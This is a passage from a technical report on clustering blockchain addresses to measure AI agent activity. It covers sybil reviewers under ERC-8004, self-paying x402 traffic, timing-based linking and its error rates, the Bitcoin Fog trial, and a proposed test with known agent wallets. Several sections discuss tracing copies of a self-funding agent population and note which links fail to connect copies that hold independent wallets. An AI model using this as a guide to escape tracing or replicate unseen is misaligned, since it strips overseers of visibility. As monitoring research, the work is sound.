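ERC-8004 bars an agent's owner from reviewing it, but the ban covers only the owner's registered addresses, so an owner could get around it with a freshly funded wallet. Xiong and colleagues applied the first-funder rule to the standard's review records to find out how many reviewers might be such wallets.

The heuristic links each reviewer to the address that first sent it the network's own currency. If A first funded reviewer B and B first funded reviewer C, both B and C belong to a tree with A at its root. Identical addresses on different networks count as one, so a funder with one reviewer on Ethereum and another on Base also forms a group with them. Smart contracts do not count as funders, because a contract that hands out coins may be public infrastructure.

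| Network | Reviewers | Flagged reviewers | Reviews by flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Some of the groups are convincing. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all reviews on that network. Nearly three-quarters of the scores in those reviews were exactly 70, which is hard to explain innocently.

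The evidence is weaker for the flagged reviewers as a whole. The rule excludes contracts as funders, but it doesn't exclude exchanges, which commonly pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts. If 600 of 1,000 honest reviewers had withdrawn their first ether from the same few exchange wallets, the rule as stated would flag all 600. A platform that sends each new user a little ether for fees would have the same effect. Xiong and colleagues call the groups candidates and have no list of known controllers to test them against.

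The contract exclusion can also miss real groups. Xiong and colleagues traced 155 of 157 contract-funded reviewers to the accounts that had triggered the payments. One account had funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each wallet gave the top score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 never sent another transaction. The exclusion would have left this group out of the flagged total.

The flags suggest that the number of independent reviewers is probably well below 3,073 on Base and 618 on Ethereum, but they don't show whether a given reviewer is an AI agent.

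### Payments that stay inside one cluster

Ling and colleagues built a network in which each address is a point and each USDC transfer is an arrow. The transfers are x402 payments, transfers that fund a payer, and sweeps, which move USDC out of an address that collects payments. Ling and colleagues called the main collecting addresses hubs.

For each large hub, Ling and colleagues looked up who had funded its payers. If the payers traced back to one funder whose money went almost only to that hub's payers, they merged the funder, payers and hub into one cluster. This condition is stricter than Xiong and colleagues' rule. Exchanges fail it because their customers don't all pay the same hub. Ling and colleagues also did not use exchanges, bridges, routers or facilitators as a basis for any merge.

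The second rule links addresses that share an improbable ending, which people can get by generating keys until one fits. A random address has a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending in four given characters, so about seven or eight of the 491,587 payers would share any given four-character ending by accident. For eight given characters, the chance is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

They then sorted every payment into one of three tiers.

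| Tier | Condition | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An address pays itself, or the payment is in a cluster that no money leaves | 21.20% | $23,862,638 | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one linked cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7,423,344 | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no cluster | 15.02% | $12,835,402 | 29.09% |

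Almost all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025. No money had to change hands, and the facilitator covered the fees. About 1.5 million more came from four clusters in which every dollar that reached the hub went back to addresses within the cluster. The remaining 0.4 million or so came from other wallets paying themselves.

The largest internal cluster belongs to the service lnpay. Its funder put 40 or 50 USDC into each of 337 wallets. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's hub and none to an outside seller, and the hub sent $408,848 of the $415,765 it received back to the funder. Because the remaining $6,917 went elsewhere, Ling and colleagues classified the payments as internal rather than fictitious. They also calculated the share of each cluster's payments that went to outsiders, which for one cluster was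 about one in 7,800.

Clustering greatly reduces the apparent number of participants. The 112 busiest addresses account for half of all payments on Base, but after clustering, three operators account for the same share.

Ling and colleagues also tried to estimate how much of the value came from independent customers. Removing only the fictitious payments gave an upper limit of $20,258,746, about 46% of the total. Counting only the unattributed payments to services in Coinbase's public catalogue gave a lower figure of $187,861, less than a hundredth of the upper limit.

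The lower figure isn't a guaranteed minimum, because the payer and seller in an unattributed payment may be the same party even though the analyst found no link between them. Ling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that sellers outside the catalogue may be real businesses, which is one reason the true amount could be well above $187,861.

Ling and colleagues examined the 457,400 payers without a cluster. Seven people judged a sample of payers from summaries of their behaviour, and three statistical models trained on 438 of these judgements flagged 87.8% of the unclustered payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. Real agents also make small, regular, automated payments, so the judges may have mistaken some of them for manufactured traffic. Ling and colleagues therefore left this estimate out of their main results.

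### One funder, many payers

Suppose a company runs wallets for 300 customers' agents. The customers pay by card, and the company puts $50 from its treasury into each agent's wallet. The agents buy data through the company's gateway, and the company pays the data suppliers by bank transfer. At the end of each day, it returns the gateway's receipts to the treasury. The blockchain shows one address funding 300 wallets, those wallets paying a second address, and the second address sending the money back to the first. Someone who wanted to make a service look more popular could create the same record with 300 wallets and no customers.

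Ling and colleagues warn that a custodial platform and a pool for wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to simulate demand, both have one funder and many payers. They consider a return flow from the seller to the buyer's funder better evidence, because an ordinary x402 payment gives the seller no reason to send money there. In the invented example, though, the seller and the funder are the same company, and the return flow has an innocent purpose. For this reason, Ling and colleagues claim only that internal payments can't count as independent adoption, not that each cluster has a single controller.

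Ling and colleagues cite lnpay's product page to show that funding many agent wallets from one treasury is an ordinary, legitimate arrangement, and lnpay also runs the largest cluster of internal payments. Its 337 wallets could belong to one program paying itself or to 337 customers, and it isn't possible to tell which from the ledger.

They tested how much their total depends on shared funding alone. The three largest internal clusters, which account for 51.18% of all payments, each had at least two kinds of evidence, such as the return flow at lnpay. If every other internal cluster consisted of independent parties, the fictitious and internal share would fall from 84.98% to 72.38%. Without lnpay it would be 61.90%. These figures show that the result doesn't depend on one cluster, but they are not error rates. A second signal, such as a hub advertised under the company's own domain, fits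 a custodian just as well as a wash-trading pool, so it can confirm that a cluster is real but not who owns the money in it.

On Solana, one funder was the first to fund 56.59% of the 227,133 x402 payers, or about 128,500 addresses, and one address received 64.5% of all payments. This concentration resembles the pattern on Base, but Ling and colleagues didn't sort Solana payments into tiers because they lacked the full network of transfers. The 128,500 addresses could be one operator's wallets or those of a popular platform's users. If they belong to a platform's users, counting them as one agent would undercount agents by up to five orders of magnitude.

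### What the links reveal about copies

Whether a link helps an analyst study a self-funding population depends on how the copies manage their money. The table is for an analyst who has already identified a few of the population's addresses.

| Link | What it is evidence of | Typical false merge | What it could reveal about copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner key of smart accounts | Control, if the key can spend alone | Customers of a wallet company | Copies that share a key |
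| Token approval | Permission to spend a set amount | An operator's savings and an agent's budget | Copies that draw on a founder's account |
| Sweep into one address | Control, if the address isn't a service | Customers of an exchange | Copies that pool their surplus |
| Reused deposit address | One exchange customer | Customers of the same seller | A human who cashes out for several copies |
| First funder | Who provided the starting money | Customers of an exchange or platform | Which copy started which |
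| Submitter or fee payer | Usually only a shared service | Users of a facilitator | Little, unless the copies run their own service |

Copies of an agent that have independent wallets are the hardest to link. Owner keys and sweeps won't connect them, and a copy without a legal identity probably has no exchange account. The remaining link, the first funder, is weak evidence of control. But it can help an analyst who studies a population trace descent, because a parent that starts a copy has to give it money or pay its bills.

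Suppose a founder funds four copies and each of these funds four more, which makes 21 wallets and 210 true pairs. If every transfer goes directly from parent to child, the funding tree links all 210. If one of the first four copies was funded through an exchange, the analyst has to stop tracing there to avoid adding the exchange's other customers to the cluster. That copy and its four descendants then form a separate cluster with 10 pairs, and the other 16 wallets form one with 120, so the missing link lowers recall to 62%.

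The first-funder rule can also add false branches to the tree. If a seller creates a new receiving address for each customer, an agent's payment will be the first money its address receives, and the rule will count that address as the agent's child. To tell a seller's address from a copy of the agent, the analyst has to look at what the address does next. A copy would be expected to buy computing power and earn its own money, while a seller's address will probably just forward the money to the seller's main account.

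Payments between copies for services also make it harder to estimate whether a population supports itself. Each payment looks like income for the copy that receives it, but the population as a whole can fund itself only with revenue from outsiders. The 337 lnpay wallets received $1,261,430 in x402 payments, of which $314 came from outside the group.

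## Linking addresses by timing and behaviour

Some pairs of addresses have none of the links described in the previous sections. For example, an operator might fund two agent wallets through an exchange, give each its own key and never move money between them. The ledger still records when each wallet paid, whom it paid and on what terms. An analyst can compare these records and infer that two addresses with very similar habits have the same controller. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* mentions temporal behaviour as a possible addition to the common-input heuristic.

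Similar timing and behaviour are weaker evidence of common control than a shared key or a sweep, because unrelated addresses can also resemble each other. People in the same time zone tend to transact at similar hours, and copies of one program run by unrelated operators can behave almost identically.

### Turning habits into numbers

An analyst can compare addresses on five main signals:

- the hours of the day at which each is active
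- the intervals between its transactions
- how quickly it reacts to public events, such as a sudden price change
- the fees it offers
- which programs and addresses it deals with, and in what proportions

*Illicit Activity Detection in Bitcoin Transactions* treats the intervals between consecutive transactions as a biometric, a trait that can identify a person. Each transaction carries the time of its block. Ethereum adds a block every twelve seconds and Bitcoin about every ten minutes, so the intervals don't show smaller differences in reaction time.

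To compare two addresses, the analyst turns each one's habits into a list of numbers, called a vector, and calculates the distance between the vectors. In this invented example, the numbers are the shares of each address's payments made in each of four parts of the day.

| Address | Payments | 00–06 | 06–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
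| C | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The usual (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the summed squared differences:

d(A, B) = √(0² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0²) ≈ 0.14

d(A, C) = √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.62

B is much closer to A than C is, so B is the better candidate to share an owner with A. But the ranking depends on which signals go into the vector and on their scale. Suppose the analyst adds a fifth number, the average fee relative to the network's average that day, and it is 1.0 for A and C but 1.6 for B. B and C are then both 0.62 from A, and the analyst can't choose between them by distance.

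Short histories are a bigger problem. If one person makes two sets of five payments, both following A's habits, chance alone would put the two sets about 0.5 apart, nearly as far as C is from A. With 100 payments in each set, the typical distance falls to 0.11.

### Tests on people

In a 2015 conference paper, Monaco tried to recognise Bitcoin users from their transactions over time. He compared monthly samples of activity from users who had started between 100 and 1,000 transactions a month in at least six different months. The features he used included timestamps, the flow of coins, and the number of inputs and outputs. He concluded that long-term behaviour reveals who holds an account.

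Monaco's users had at least 600 transactions each, far more than most addresses have. Recognising the same account from month to month is also easier than linking two accounts that one person uses for different purposes. Monaco later co-supervised a thesis by Loy and Lee (2020), *Unmasking User Identities by Clustering Addresses and Analyzing Behavior*, which applied machine learning to the problem. *Behaviour Fingerprint of the Bitcoin Market* (Chen, 2025) describes Bitcoin traders with twelve features that measure how often they trade, how long they wait between trades and how much of the time they are active.

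Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020), in *Blockchain is Watching You*, tested whether they could use similarity to link Ethereum addresses that have the same owner. They found pairs to test through the Ethereum Name Service, which lets people use a name such as alice.eth in place of an address. They collected names that people had published on Twitter and kept the 129 with exactly two addresses. For each of these addresses, they ranked the others in a collection of 3,321 by similarity and checked how high its true partner came. All 3,321 had sent at least five transactions, and the researchers had tried to choose ordinary users rather than bots.

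They tested three kinds of signal. The time-of-day vector contained the mean, median and standard deviation of an account's transaction times, plus the share of transactions in each part of the day. It worked best when they divided the day into four to six parts. The fee vector was built the same way from gas prices (the fee rates that senders offer), divided by the network's average for the day. It did worse, probably because most people accept the gas price their wallet suggests.

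The third signal was an account's position in the network of transactions. Béres and colleagues used programs that assign each account 128 numbers, so that accounts with similar surroundings get similar numbers. The two best programs were almost 20% more likely than the time and fee vectors to rank the true partner among the closest 100.

Combining those two programs gave the best result, 1.6 bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 1.6 bits cut 3,321 candidates to about 1,100. Finding the true partner would take 11.7 bits. The result was clearly better than guessing but far too weak to establish a link, even though these people had published their names and had little reason to keep their two accounts apart.

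Matching by behaviour worked better when other evidence had narrowed the search. Béres and colleagues also tried to match withdrawals from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins, to the accounts that had made the deposits. Only depositors could be candidates, which left an average of about 400 for the smallest deposit amount. When the deposit was known to be less than a day old, the average fell to about 12, and a combination of daily activity and network position typically ranked the right account in the top five.

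That figure leaves out every withdrawal with an older deposit. Béres and colleagues estimate that including those withdrawals would add about 63 places to the average rank. The correct answers also came from careless users, such as people who had sent money directly between the two accounts.

### How agents behave in time

People's daily rhythm comes from sleep. An agent that runs on its own schedule doesn't sleep, but an agent that acts on a person's requests is busy when that person is awake. Ling and colleagues measured this in x402 payments on Base with an "hour-of-day amplitude", which is zero for a payer that is equally active around the clock and rises as the payments bunch together. If a payer makes *n* payments at hours *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, it can be written as

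amplitude = (2/*n*) × √[(Σ cos(2π*h*/24))² + (Σ sin(2π*h*/24))²].

The score reaches its maximum of 2 when all payments come at the same time of day. Someone who paid at a steady rate through a sixteen-hour waking day would score about 0.83. The score doesn't depend on which hours are busy, so it works for any time zone.

Ling and colleagues compared three groups of payers. One group paid services that were listed in Coinbase's public catalogue and didn't belong to any known cluster. The other two made internal or fictitious payments, as defined in the previous section.

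| Payers | Median amplitude | Active on one day only | Median time from first to last payment | Four-week survivors per one-week survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of catalogue services | 0.79 | 6.08% | 16 days | 0.59 |
| Internal payments | 0.12 | 2.09% | 48 days | 0.80 |
| Fictitious payments | 0.08 | 2.13% | 220 days | 0.94 |

The customers' median of 0.79 is close to the score for a sixteen-hour day, which suggests that many of these payers had people behind them. A randomly chosen customer has a higher amplitude than a randomly chosen fictitious payer 85% of the time, and a higher amplitude than a randomly chosen payer with internal payments 78% of the time. The groups overlap partly because 7.4% of the internal payers score above 1.5, and Ling and colleagues acknowledge that some may be serving real human demand.

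These results separate groups of payers but don't test whether two addresses have the same controller. Ling and colleagues also calculated the amplitude only for payers with at least 50 payments. With fewer payments, the amplitude would mostly reflect chance, and even 50 payments at random times would give an amplitude of about 0.24. Across the whole network, 72.64% of payers were active on only one day, so they have no daily rhythm to compare.

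Ling and colleagues also count sustained, perfectly regular payment intervals as evidence of manufactured traffic. A genuine agent usually pays when a need arises, so its intervals vary, while a script that manufactures payments can send them at a fixed interval of a few seconds. They do not treat regularity as proof, because a legitimate agent may also pay on an exact schedule.

### Why agents cause both kinds of error

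Two unrelated agents that work around the clock have nearly the same time-of-day vector, with about a quarter of their payments in each of the four parts of the day. With 1,000 payments each, their vectors would typically be only 0.04 apart, while two samples of 100 payments from one person are 0.11 apart. A threshold loose enough to link the person's two samples would therefore also link the two agents.

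More precise timing helps only if the agents' schedules differ. Suppose 1,000 unrelated agents on Base each pay for a price check every ten minutes, starting whenever their operators switched them on. Base adds a block every two seconds, so a ten-minute cycle has 300 possible starting points. About 1,665 of the 499,500 pairs of agents would share a starting point by chance. If the software instead runs every check on the hour and every ten minutes after, all 1,000 agents pay at the same moments.

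Many agents may well share software or set-ups. Xiong and colleagues found that placeholders created in batches and entries built from templates dominate the ERC-8004 registries. Agents built from one template may inherit its schedule, payment settings and list of data suppliers. Similar behaviour might therefore help trace copies of one original agent, but agents run by unrelated operators who installed the same package would look the same.

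The remaining signals are not much better for x402 payers. Fees depend on the facilitator, and the choice of sellers does little to tell payers apart. On Solana, 95.44% of payers sent at least 90% of their payments to one recipient, so regular customers of a popular seller would have nearly identical vectors.

Outside events can also make unrelated wallets act at the same time. On 25 October 2025, the daily number of x402 payments on Base rose by 1.46 million as people paid for a new token called PING. Two wallets that made their first payments that day may have had only PING in common. An outage at a model provider could make thousands of unrelated agents stop and restart together.

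False splits happen because one agent can do several jobs. Suppose an agent buys market data day and night from one address and uses another to pay for research that staff request between 06:00 and 18:00. The first address has a vector of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and the second has (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The distance between them is 0.5, more than ten times the typical distance between two unrelated agents that run around the clock.

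### Two wrong links in a million

Even a very accurate timing test would fail if an analyst applied it to every pair of addresses. The 491,587 payers on Base form

491,587 × 491,586 / 2 ≈ 120.8 billion pairs.

If the test wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a million, it would create about 121,000 wrong links. Each link joins two addresses, so an address would have about 0.49 wrong links on average.

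That average determines whether these links merge much of the population into one cluster. Starting from one address, an analyst follows its wrong links to other addresses, then follows theirs, and so on. The chain soon ends if each new address leads to fewer than one further address on average, but if it leads to more than one, the chain may continue until it includes a large share of the population. In a random graph, where every pair has the same small chance of a link, a giant cluster therefore forms once the average passes one. With 491,587 addresses, the average reaches one at a false match rate of 1/491,587, or about two in a million.

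Above that point, the share *S* of addresses in the giant cluster satisfies *S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*), where *c* is the average number of wrong links per address.

| False match rate | Wrong links | Average per address | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 121,000 | 0.49 | a few dozen addresses |
| 3 in a million | 362,000 | 1.47 | 57% of all addresses |
| 4 in a million | 483,000 | 1.97 | 79% |
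| 10 in a million | 1.2 million | 4.92 | 99% |

This is another form of the cluster collapse that wrong change links caused on Bitcoin. To stay below the threshold, a test must rule out all but one in 491,587 unrelated candidates, which takes about 18.9 bits of information. The best method Béres and colleagues tried provided 1.6 bits. They argue that this gain depends little on the number of candidates, so the method would leave about 162,000 possible partners for each x402 payer.

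The calculation is optimistic because it starts from single addresses. In practice, an analyst would add timing links to clusters that other heuristics have already built, so a wrong link would merge two whole clusters. At a false match rate of one in a million, the 337 wallets in lnpay's cluster would have about 166 wrong links in total. If every controller had ten correctly linked addresses, the threshold would fall from two in a million to two in ten million.

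The random graph also assumes that errors are independent, so that a wrong match between one pair doesn't change the chance of a wrong match between any other. Shared schedules break this assumption. If 10,000 unrelated agents run the same package with the same default schedule, a timing test may match all of them with each other, creating about 50 million wrong links, over 400 times as many as in the one-in-a-million example. At first these links stay within the group, whereas independent errors spread across the population. But once the analyst adds funding links or sweeps, each agent brings its operator's other addresses into the cluster.

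An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss this, because only about 0.04% of all pairs of payers would consist of two agents from that group. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would contain 0.4 such pairs on average, with a 66% chance of containing none. The analyst could then find no errors and wrongly conclude that the test was safe.

### Using timing to check other links

A reasonable working rule is to use timing only to confirm or reject links already suspected from other evidence, because what a match shows depends on how likely the pair was to have a common controller beforehand. If half of all pairs with the same controller match on timing, but only one in 1,000 unrelated pairs does, a match multiplies the odds of a common controller by 500. If a funding link had already made the odds even, they rise to 500 to 1 in favour. If the analyst picked the pair from the whole population, where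 perhaps one pair in a million has the same controller, the odds after a match are still 2,000 to 1 against.

The funding rule is too strict for the three wallets that paid themselves 27.1 million times. Their first money came from two exchanges, Binance and Gate, so the rule couldn't link them. But all three made their last payments within the same two seconds on 28 November 2025, and Ling and colleagues treat them as one campaign. The timing is convincing because it was compared across only three wallets, already singled out by their strange behaviour. Among all 491,587 payers, about 20,000 pairs would stop within two seconds of each other by chance, even if their last payments were spread evenly over the 280 days.

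A better version of the rule would let the analyst link addresses by timing within a small group selected for other reasons. The Tornado Cash results support this, because behaviour was most useful when there were only a few possible depositors.

Timing is less useful for rejecting links, at least with agents. Suppose a funding link is 90% likely to be correct, but the two addresses are active at very different hours. For people, perhaps 10% of same-owner pairs and 70% of unrelated pairs would differ that much, and the link's probability would fall to 56%. For agents, the share of same-controller pairs that differ that much might be 60%, because one agent or operator often has several jobs running, and the probability would fall only to 89%.

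Server logs can rule out a link between an address and a particular instance of an agent. If the server was off for six hours and the address kept making new payments, the instance on that server didn't control the address. The operator may still control both.

### Counting one cause twice

Combining several weak signals seems to be a way around these limits. Suppose an analyst initially puts the odds that two agents have the same controller at 1 to 100. The two agents match on schedule, validity period (how long a signed payment authorisation can be used) and choice of data supplier. Suppose also that pairs with the same controller always match on these signals, while one unrelated pair in twenty matches on each. If the signals are independent, each match multiplies the odds by 20. Three matches multiply them by 8,000, to 80 to 1 in favour.

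But if all three settings come from the same software package, an unrelated pair that matches on one will match on the others too. The three matches then count as one, and the odds are still 5 to 1 against.

*The Complex Community Structure of the Bitcoin Address Correspondence Network* (Fischer, Palechor and colleagues, 2021) connects two addresses whenever any of seven heuristics links them, and weights the connection by the number of times this happens. Several heuristics can pick the same change address in one transaction, for instance because its output is smaller than every input, the address is new and its format matches the inputs. Those three matches add three to the weight, as much as three separate transactions that each link the addresses once. The separate transactions are better evidence, because one misleading transaction can fool all three heuristics at once.

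An earlier method counts each heuristic at most once per pair of addresses. This keeps a repeated pattern from gaining a large weight, but the method still counts several heuristics applied to the same transaction as separate evidence.

The timing studies took some precautions against counting the same evidence twice. When Béres and colleagues tested their network method on Tornado Cash, they removed the direct transfers they had used to identify the correct answers. Ling and colleagues kept funding and sweeps out of their statistical models of payer behaviour so that agreement between the models and the clusters would be meaningful.

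Ling and colleagues also list synchronised starts as independent support for one of their largest clusters, in which 70.33% of the payers made their first payment on the same day. This evidence seems less independent than they suggest, because the shared funder and the shared start date may have the same cause. An operator who funds hundreds of wallets in one morning will often start them all that day, and so will a platform that launches a product for hundreds of customers.

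One remedy is to group signals by their likely cause and count only the strongest in each group. Another is to measure how often a match occurs among unrelated agents that use the same software, rather than among unrelated addresses in general. If 90% of those pairs have matching schedules, a schedule match multiplies the odds that two addresses are related by at most about 1.1.

An analyst can also remove a software package's default behaviour before comparing addresses, much as Béres and colleagues divided each fee by the day's average. Suppose a package makes its agents pay every ten minutes. The analyst ignores that interval and looks for departures from it, such as payments that two addresses both skipped while other agents on the same package kept paying. If both addresses miss the same five payments, spread over different days, their shared schedule can't explain it. However, the addresses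 may still belong to different customers whose agents run on the same hosting company's server.

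## Testing a clustering against known owners

An analyst may link two agent wallets because they share a funder or a schedule, but checking that link requires knowing who holds the keys. Such ground truth is scarce and usually covers one kind of owner, so a method that does well in one test may do badly on other owners.

### Where reliable records come from

When police seize a service's servers, they may obtain a list of the addresses it used. An address on the list but outside the analyst's cluster is a false split, and one in the cluster but not on the list is a false merge if the list is complete. If the operator kept some coins on a separate device, correct links to those addresses will look like false merges.

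Seized services are an unusual sample because they were large enough to attract the police and were caught. If tracing helped to catch them, the sample favours services whose addresses are easy to cluster. Their software may also be years old by the time researchers see the records.

Müller and colleagues used lists that European service providers must report to the authorities, so their data come from companies that obey the law. The lists show when a method merges two reporting companies or splits one. They are less useful for finding merges between a company and a private person, because they may be incomplete. They also leave out people and agents who hold their own keys, so they would include few copies with independent wallets.

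The flaw that let Nick reconstruct phone wallets accidentally exposed people who had not chosen to take part, which makes them a fairer sample than people who publish their addresses. But they all used one wallet library, and Nick's records didn't include any other wallets they had. A method that correctly linked someone's phone wallet to their desktop wallet would therefore appear to have made a false merge.

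The ledger can supply test cases, such as Möser and Narayanan's payments whose change became identifiable later. These cases cover only owners who were careless enough to reveal their change. Researchers can also create the owners, in a simulation or by running real agents, which gives them a complete record but means they have decided how the owners behave.

### Three seized services

Most investigators buy their clusters from a company. Lubbertsen and colleagues tested the data of Chainalysis, the market leader, against the records of three seized services: BestMixer, which mixed users' coins, and the darknet markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They interviewed police investigators about how they trace cryptocurrency, then chose three comparisons suited to that work: address overlap, money flows and address roles.

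One measure isn't enough to test a clustering, because how much money a missed address hides depends on the address's role. Suppose a market has 1,000 deposit addresses that receive 0.1 bitcoin each, and ten main addresses through which all 100 bitcoin later leave. If a provider labels only the ten main addresses, it has found 1% of the addresses but can see all the money leaving. If it labels 900 deposit addresses and no main ones, it has found 89% of the addresses but can see none of the money leaving.

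For the three services, Chainalysis's data were between 24.54% and 94.85% accurate, with less than 0.5% false positives. Lubbertsen and colleagues call the data a reliable lower bound. An investigator who relied on the data could miss up to three-quarters of a service's activity but would rarely attribute someone else's activity to it.

The range is wide partly because high coverage depends on attributing certain key addresses. A label on one address extends to its whole cluster, so a missing label can greatly reduce coverage. If a service's addresses fall into clusters of 10,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 500, a provider that has labelled one address in each cluster covers everything. Without the label in the largest cluster, coverage falls to 31%.

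Coverage also changed over time, so a test result applies to the data from a certain date. The date matters for any test that uses seized records, because providers also learn from leaks and court documents. If a provider has added addresses from a seized server to its labels, a later test against that server's records partly checks the records against themselves. The tester should use labels the provider had before the seizure.

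Lubbertsen and colleagues also tested a second provider and found that the results were difficult to generalise. A low error rate for Chainalysis is therefore not evidence about the accuracy of a competitor's clusters, even if both companies start from the common-input heuristic.

The results may not carry over to AI agents either. A provider can find some of a market's key addresses by making small test payments to it. An analyst could do the same with an agent that sells reports, but would not normally send money to an agent that only buys things.

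### The Bitcoin Fog trial

In 2024 a federal court in Washington had to decide whether a jury could hear clustering evidence that had no recorded error rate. Prosecutors had accused Roman Sterlingov of running the mixing service Bitcoin Fog. Two of their experts, Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis, relied on Chainalysis's Reactor program.

*When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) describes Reactor's three methods. The first is the common-input heuristic. The second looks for a service's "fingerprint", such as the size or locktimes of its transactions. Chainalysis learns these fingerprints partly through test payments. The third uses information from outside the blockchain, such as leaked data and addresses that exchanges share.

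The defence argued that the heuristics had not been peer reviewed and that nobody had reported their false positive rate. It called on Jonelle Still of CipherTrace, a competing company owned by Mastercard. According to Fortune (2024), Still wrote in a 41-page report that Chainalysis's attributions were "unverifiable", that the investigation was "massively incomplete", and that no standards body oversees such companies. The defence also wanted an expert, Bryan Bishop, to examine Reactor's source code. Chainalysis (2023) responded by filing a proposed order to protect the code.

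Still's evidence helped the defence less than it had hoped. She agreed that the common-input heuristic was highly reliable and called only the fingerprint method error-prone. The judge, Randolph Moss, doubted this criticism because her employer was developing its own version of the method. In February 2024 Mastercard withdrew her testimony, saying that the data she had used, collected under practices that predated its purchase of CipherTrace, were "unverifiable and unauditable". The defence replied that this was its point about the whole industry, but Fortune reports that the argument failed.

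Bisbee testified that she did not know of a single false positive, and that Reactor was if anything "underinclusive" because Chainalysis clusters cautiously. Moss accepted that the company kept no central record of errors. But under the federal rules, the side offering an expert only has to show that the method is more likely than not to be reliable. Judges assess this with the *Daubert* factors, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case. Moss found that the evidence met all four:

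- **Testing.** Experts on both sides could largely reproduce Reactor's results.
- **Peer review.** The common-input heuristic had wide academic approval, even without formal peer review.
- **Error rate.** The FBI had made undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog and traced five of its addresses by hand. Reactor had four of them in its cluster and had left out the fifth out of caution. Another company's software and the defence's own expert also supported its results.
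- **General acceptance.** Police and businesses relied widely on blockchain tracing, and regarded Chainalysis as an industry standard.

The four matches are weak evidence about error rates. With only five checks, Reactor's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to more than 99%. The checks also don't measure false merges, because the FBI started with addresses it knew to be Bitcoin Fog's. To find false merges, it would have had to start with addresses in Reactor's cluster and find out independently who controlled them.

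Reproducing the results has a similar limit. If two experts apply the common-input heuristic to the same CoinJoin, both will link the same strangers. Their agreement shows that the software applied the rule correctly, but it doesn't show that the rule was right. Bisbee's testimony has the same problem, since a company that doesn't record its errors can't reliably know how many it makes.

On the other hand, the later study by Lubbertsen and colleagues found few false positives and many missed addresses, as Bisbee had described. Prosecutors also had evidence besides the clusters, including materials found in Sterlingov's possession, forum posts and an analysis of internet addresses, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). The Justice Department announced that the jury convicted him of money laundering conspiracy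 and other crimes. Keely (2026), in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, reports that an appeals court upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service sufficiently reliable.

The ruling is a poor guide to clustering agent wallets. It concerned one large Bitcoin service, and the defence could challenge each cluster, while a study of agents might use thousands of clusters that nobody examines individually. In *SEC v. Balina* (2023), which Schwinger also describes, a court accepted an analysis of Ethereum records, but nobody disputed which address was the defendant's, so the case did not test whether an analyst can link Ethereum accounts.

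### Simulated ledgers

Gong, Chow and Yiu (2025), in *Improved Bitcoin simulation model and address heuristic method*, argue that nobody can currently give a precise error rate for Bitcoin clustering, because the true owners are unknown. They say investigators mostly use clusters as guidance, alongside other evidence. Their simulator generates Bitcoin transactions and records who owns each address, so a tester can count every wrong link.

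Gong and colleagues analysed Bitcoin's ledger up to the end of 2023 to make their simulator realistic. About 75% of transactions had only one input, so the common-input heuristic can't link any addresses in them. About 83% set no locktime and 71% used version number 1, which limits how well these traits can distinguish wallets. They also designed a new rule for identifying change and report that it made fewer errors than three existing rules.

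A simulator can match all these statistics and still be wrong about ownership. For example, 1,000 payments with two inputs each could come from 1,000 people paying once each or from ten people paying 100 times each. The shares of inputs and outputs would be the same, but the first ledger would have only small clusters and the second could have very large ones. The simulator's designers have to assume which is closer to the truth.

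The new rule's low error rates may also be partly due to how Gong and colleagues tested it. They based both the simulator and the rule on their analysis of the ledger, so the two could share a mistaken assumption that the test would not reveal. Testing the rule on real wallets with known owners would be a good check.

Simulation is more convincing for studying how errors grow. A researcher could raise the share of CoinJoins in steps and see when unrelated clusters begin to merge, which is impossible on the real ledger. Simulating AI agents would require assumptions about how often they create addresses, who funds them and how many run the same software, and the results would mostly reflect those assumptions.

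### A test with agent wallets

None of the tests described so far used wallets known to belong to AI agents. A researcher could obtain such wallets by running agents on several frameworks (software packages for building and operating agents) and recording every key the agents use.

For each address, the record should list who operates the agent, which deployment and instance use the address, which agent that agent was copied from, and who else holds the key. The researcher can then score the same clusters against each of the four meanings of "one agent". The software should make the entry as soon as it creates a key, because an agent may open a wallet that nobody asked for. An address missing from the record would appear to belong to someone else, so a correct link to it would count as a false merge.

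The agents also need different operators. If a researcher funds a hundred agents from one university account, an analyst who puts all hundred in one cluster has correctly found their operator. The test would not measure the most important false merges, which group strangers who use the same exchange, platform or software. A better design would recruit people who fund and run their agents independently, with several operators on each framework.

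The analyst should receive a few seed addresses and the public ledger, but not the record of owners. The seeds should include ordinary payment scripts and volunteers' personal wallets, so that the analyst can't assume every address belongs to an agent. A third person can keep the record, and the researcher can publish a cryptographic hash of it at the start. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code, so anyone can check later that the record is unaltered. The analyst then submits the clusters before seeing the record.

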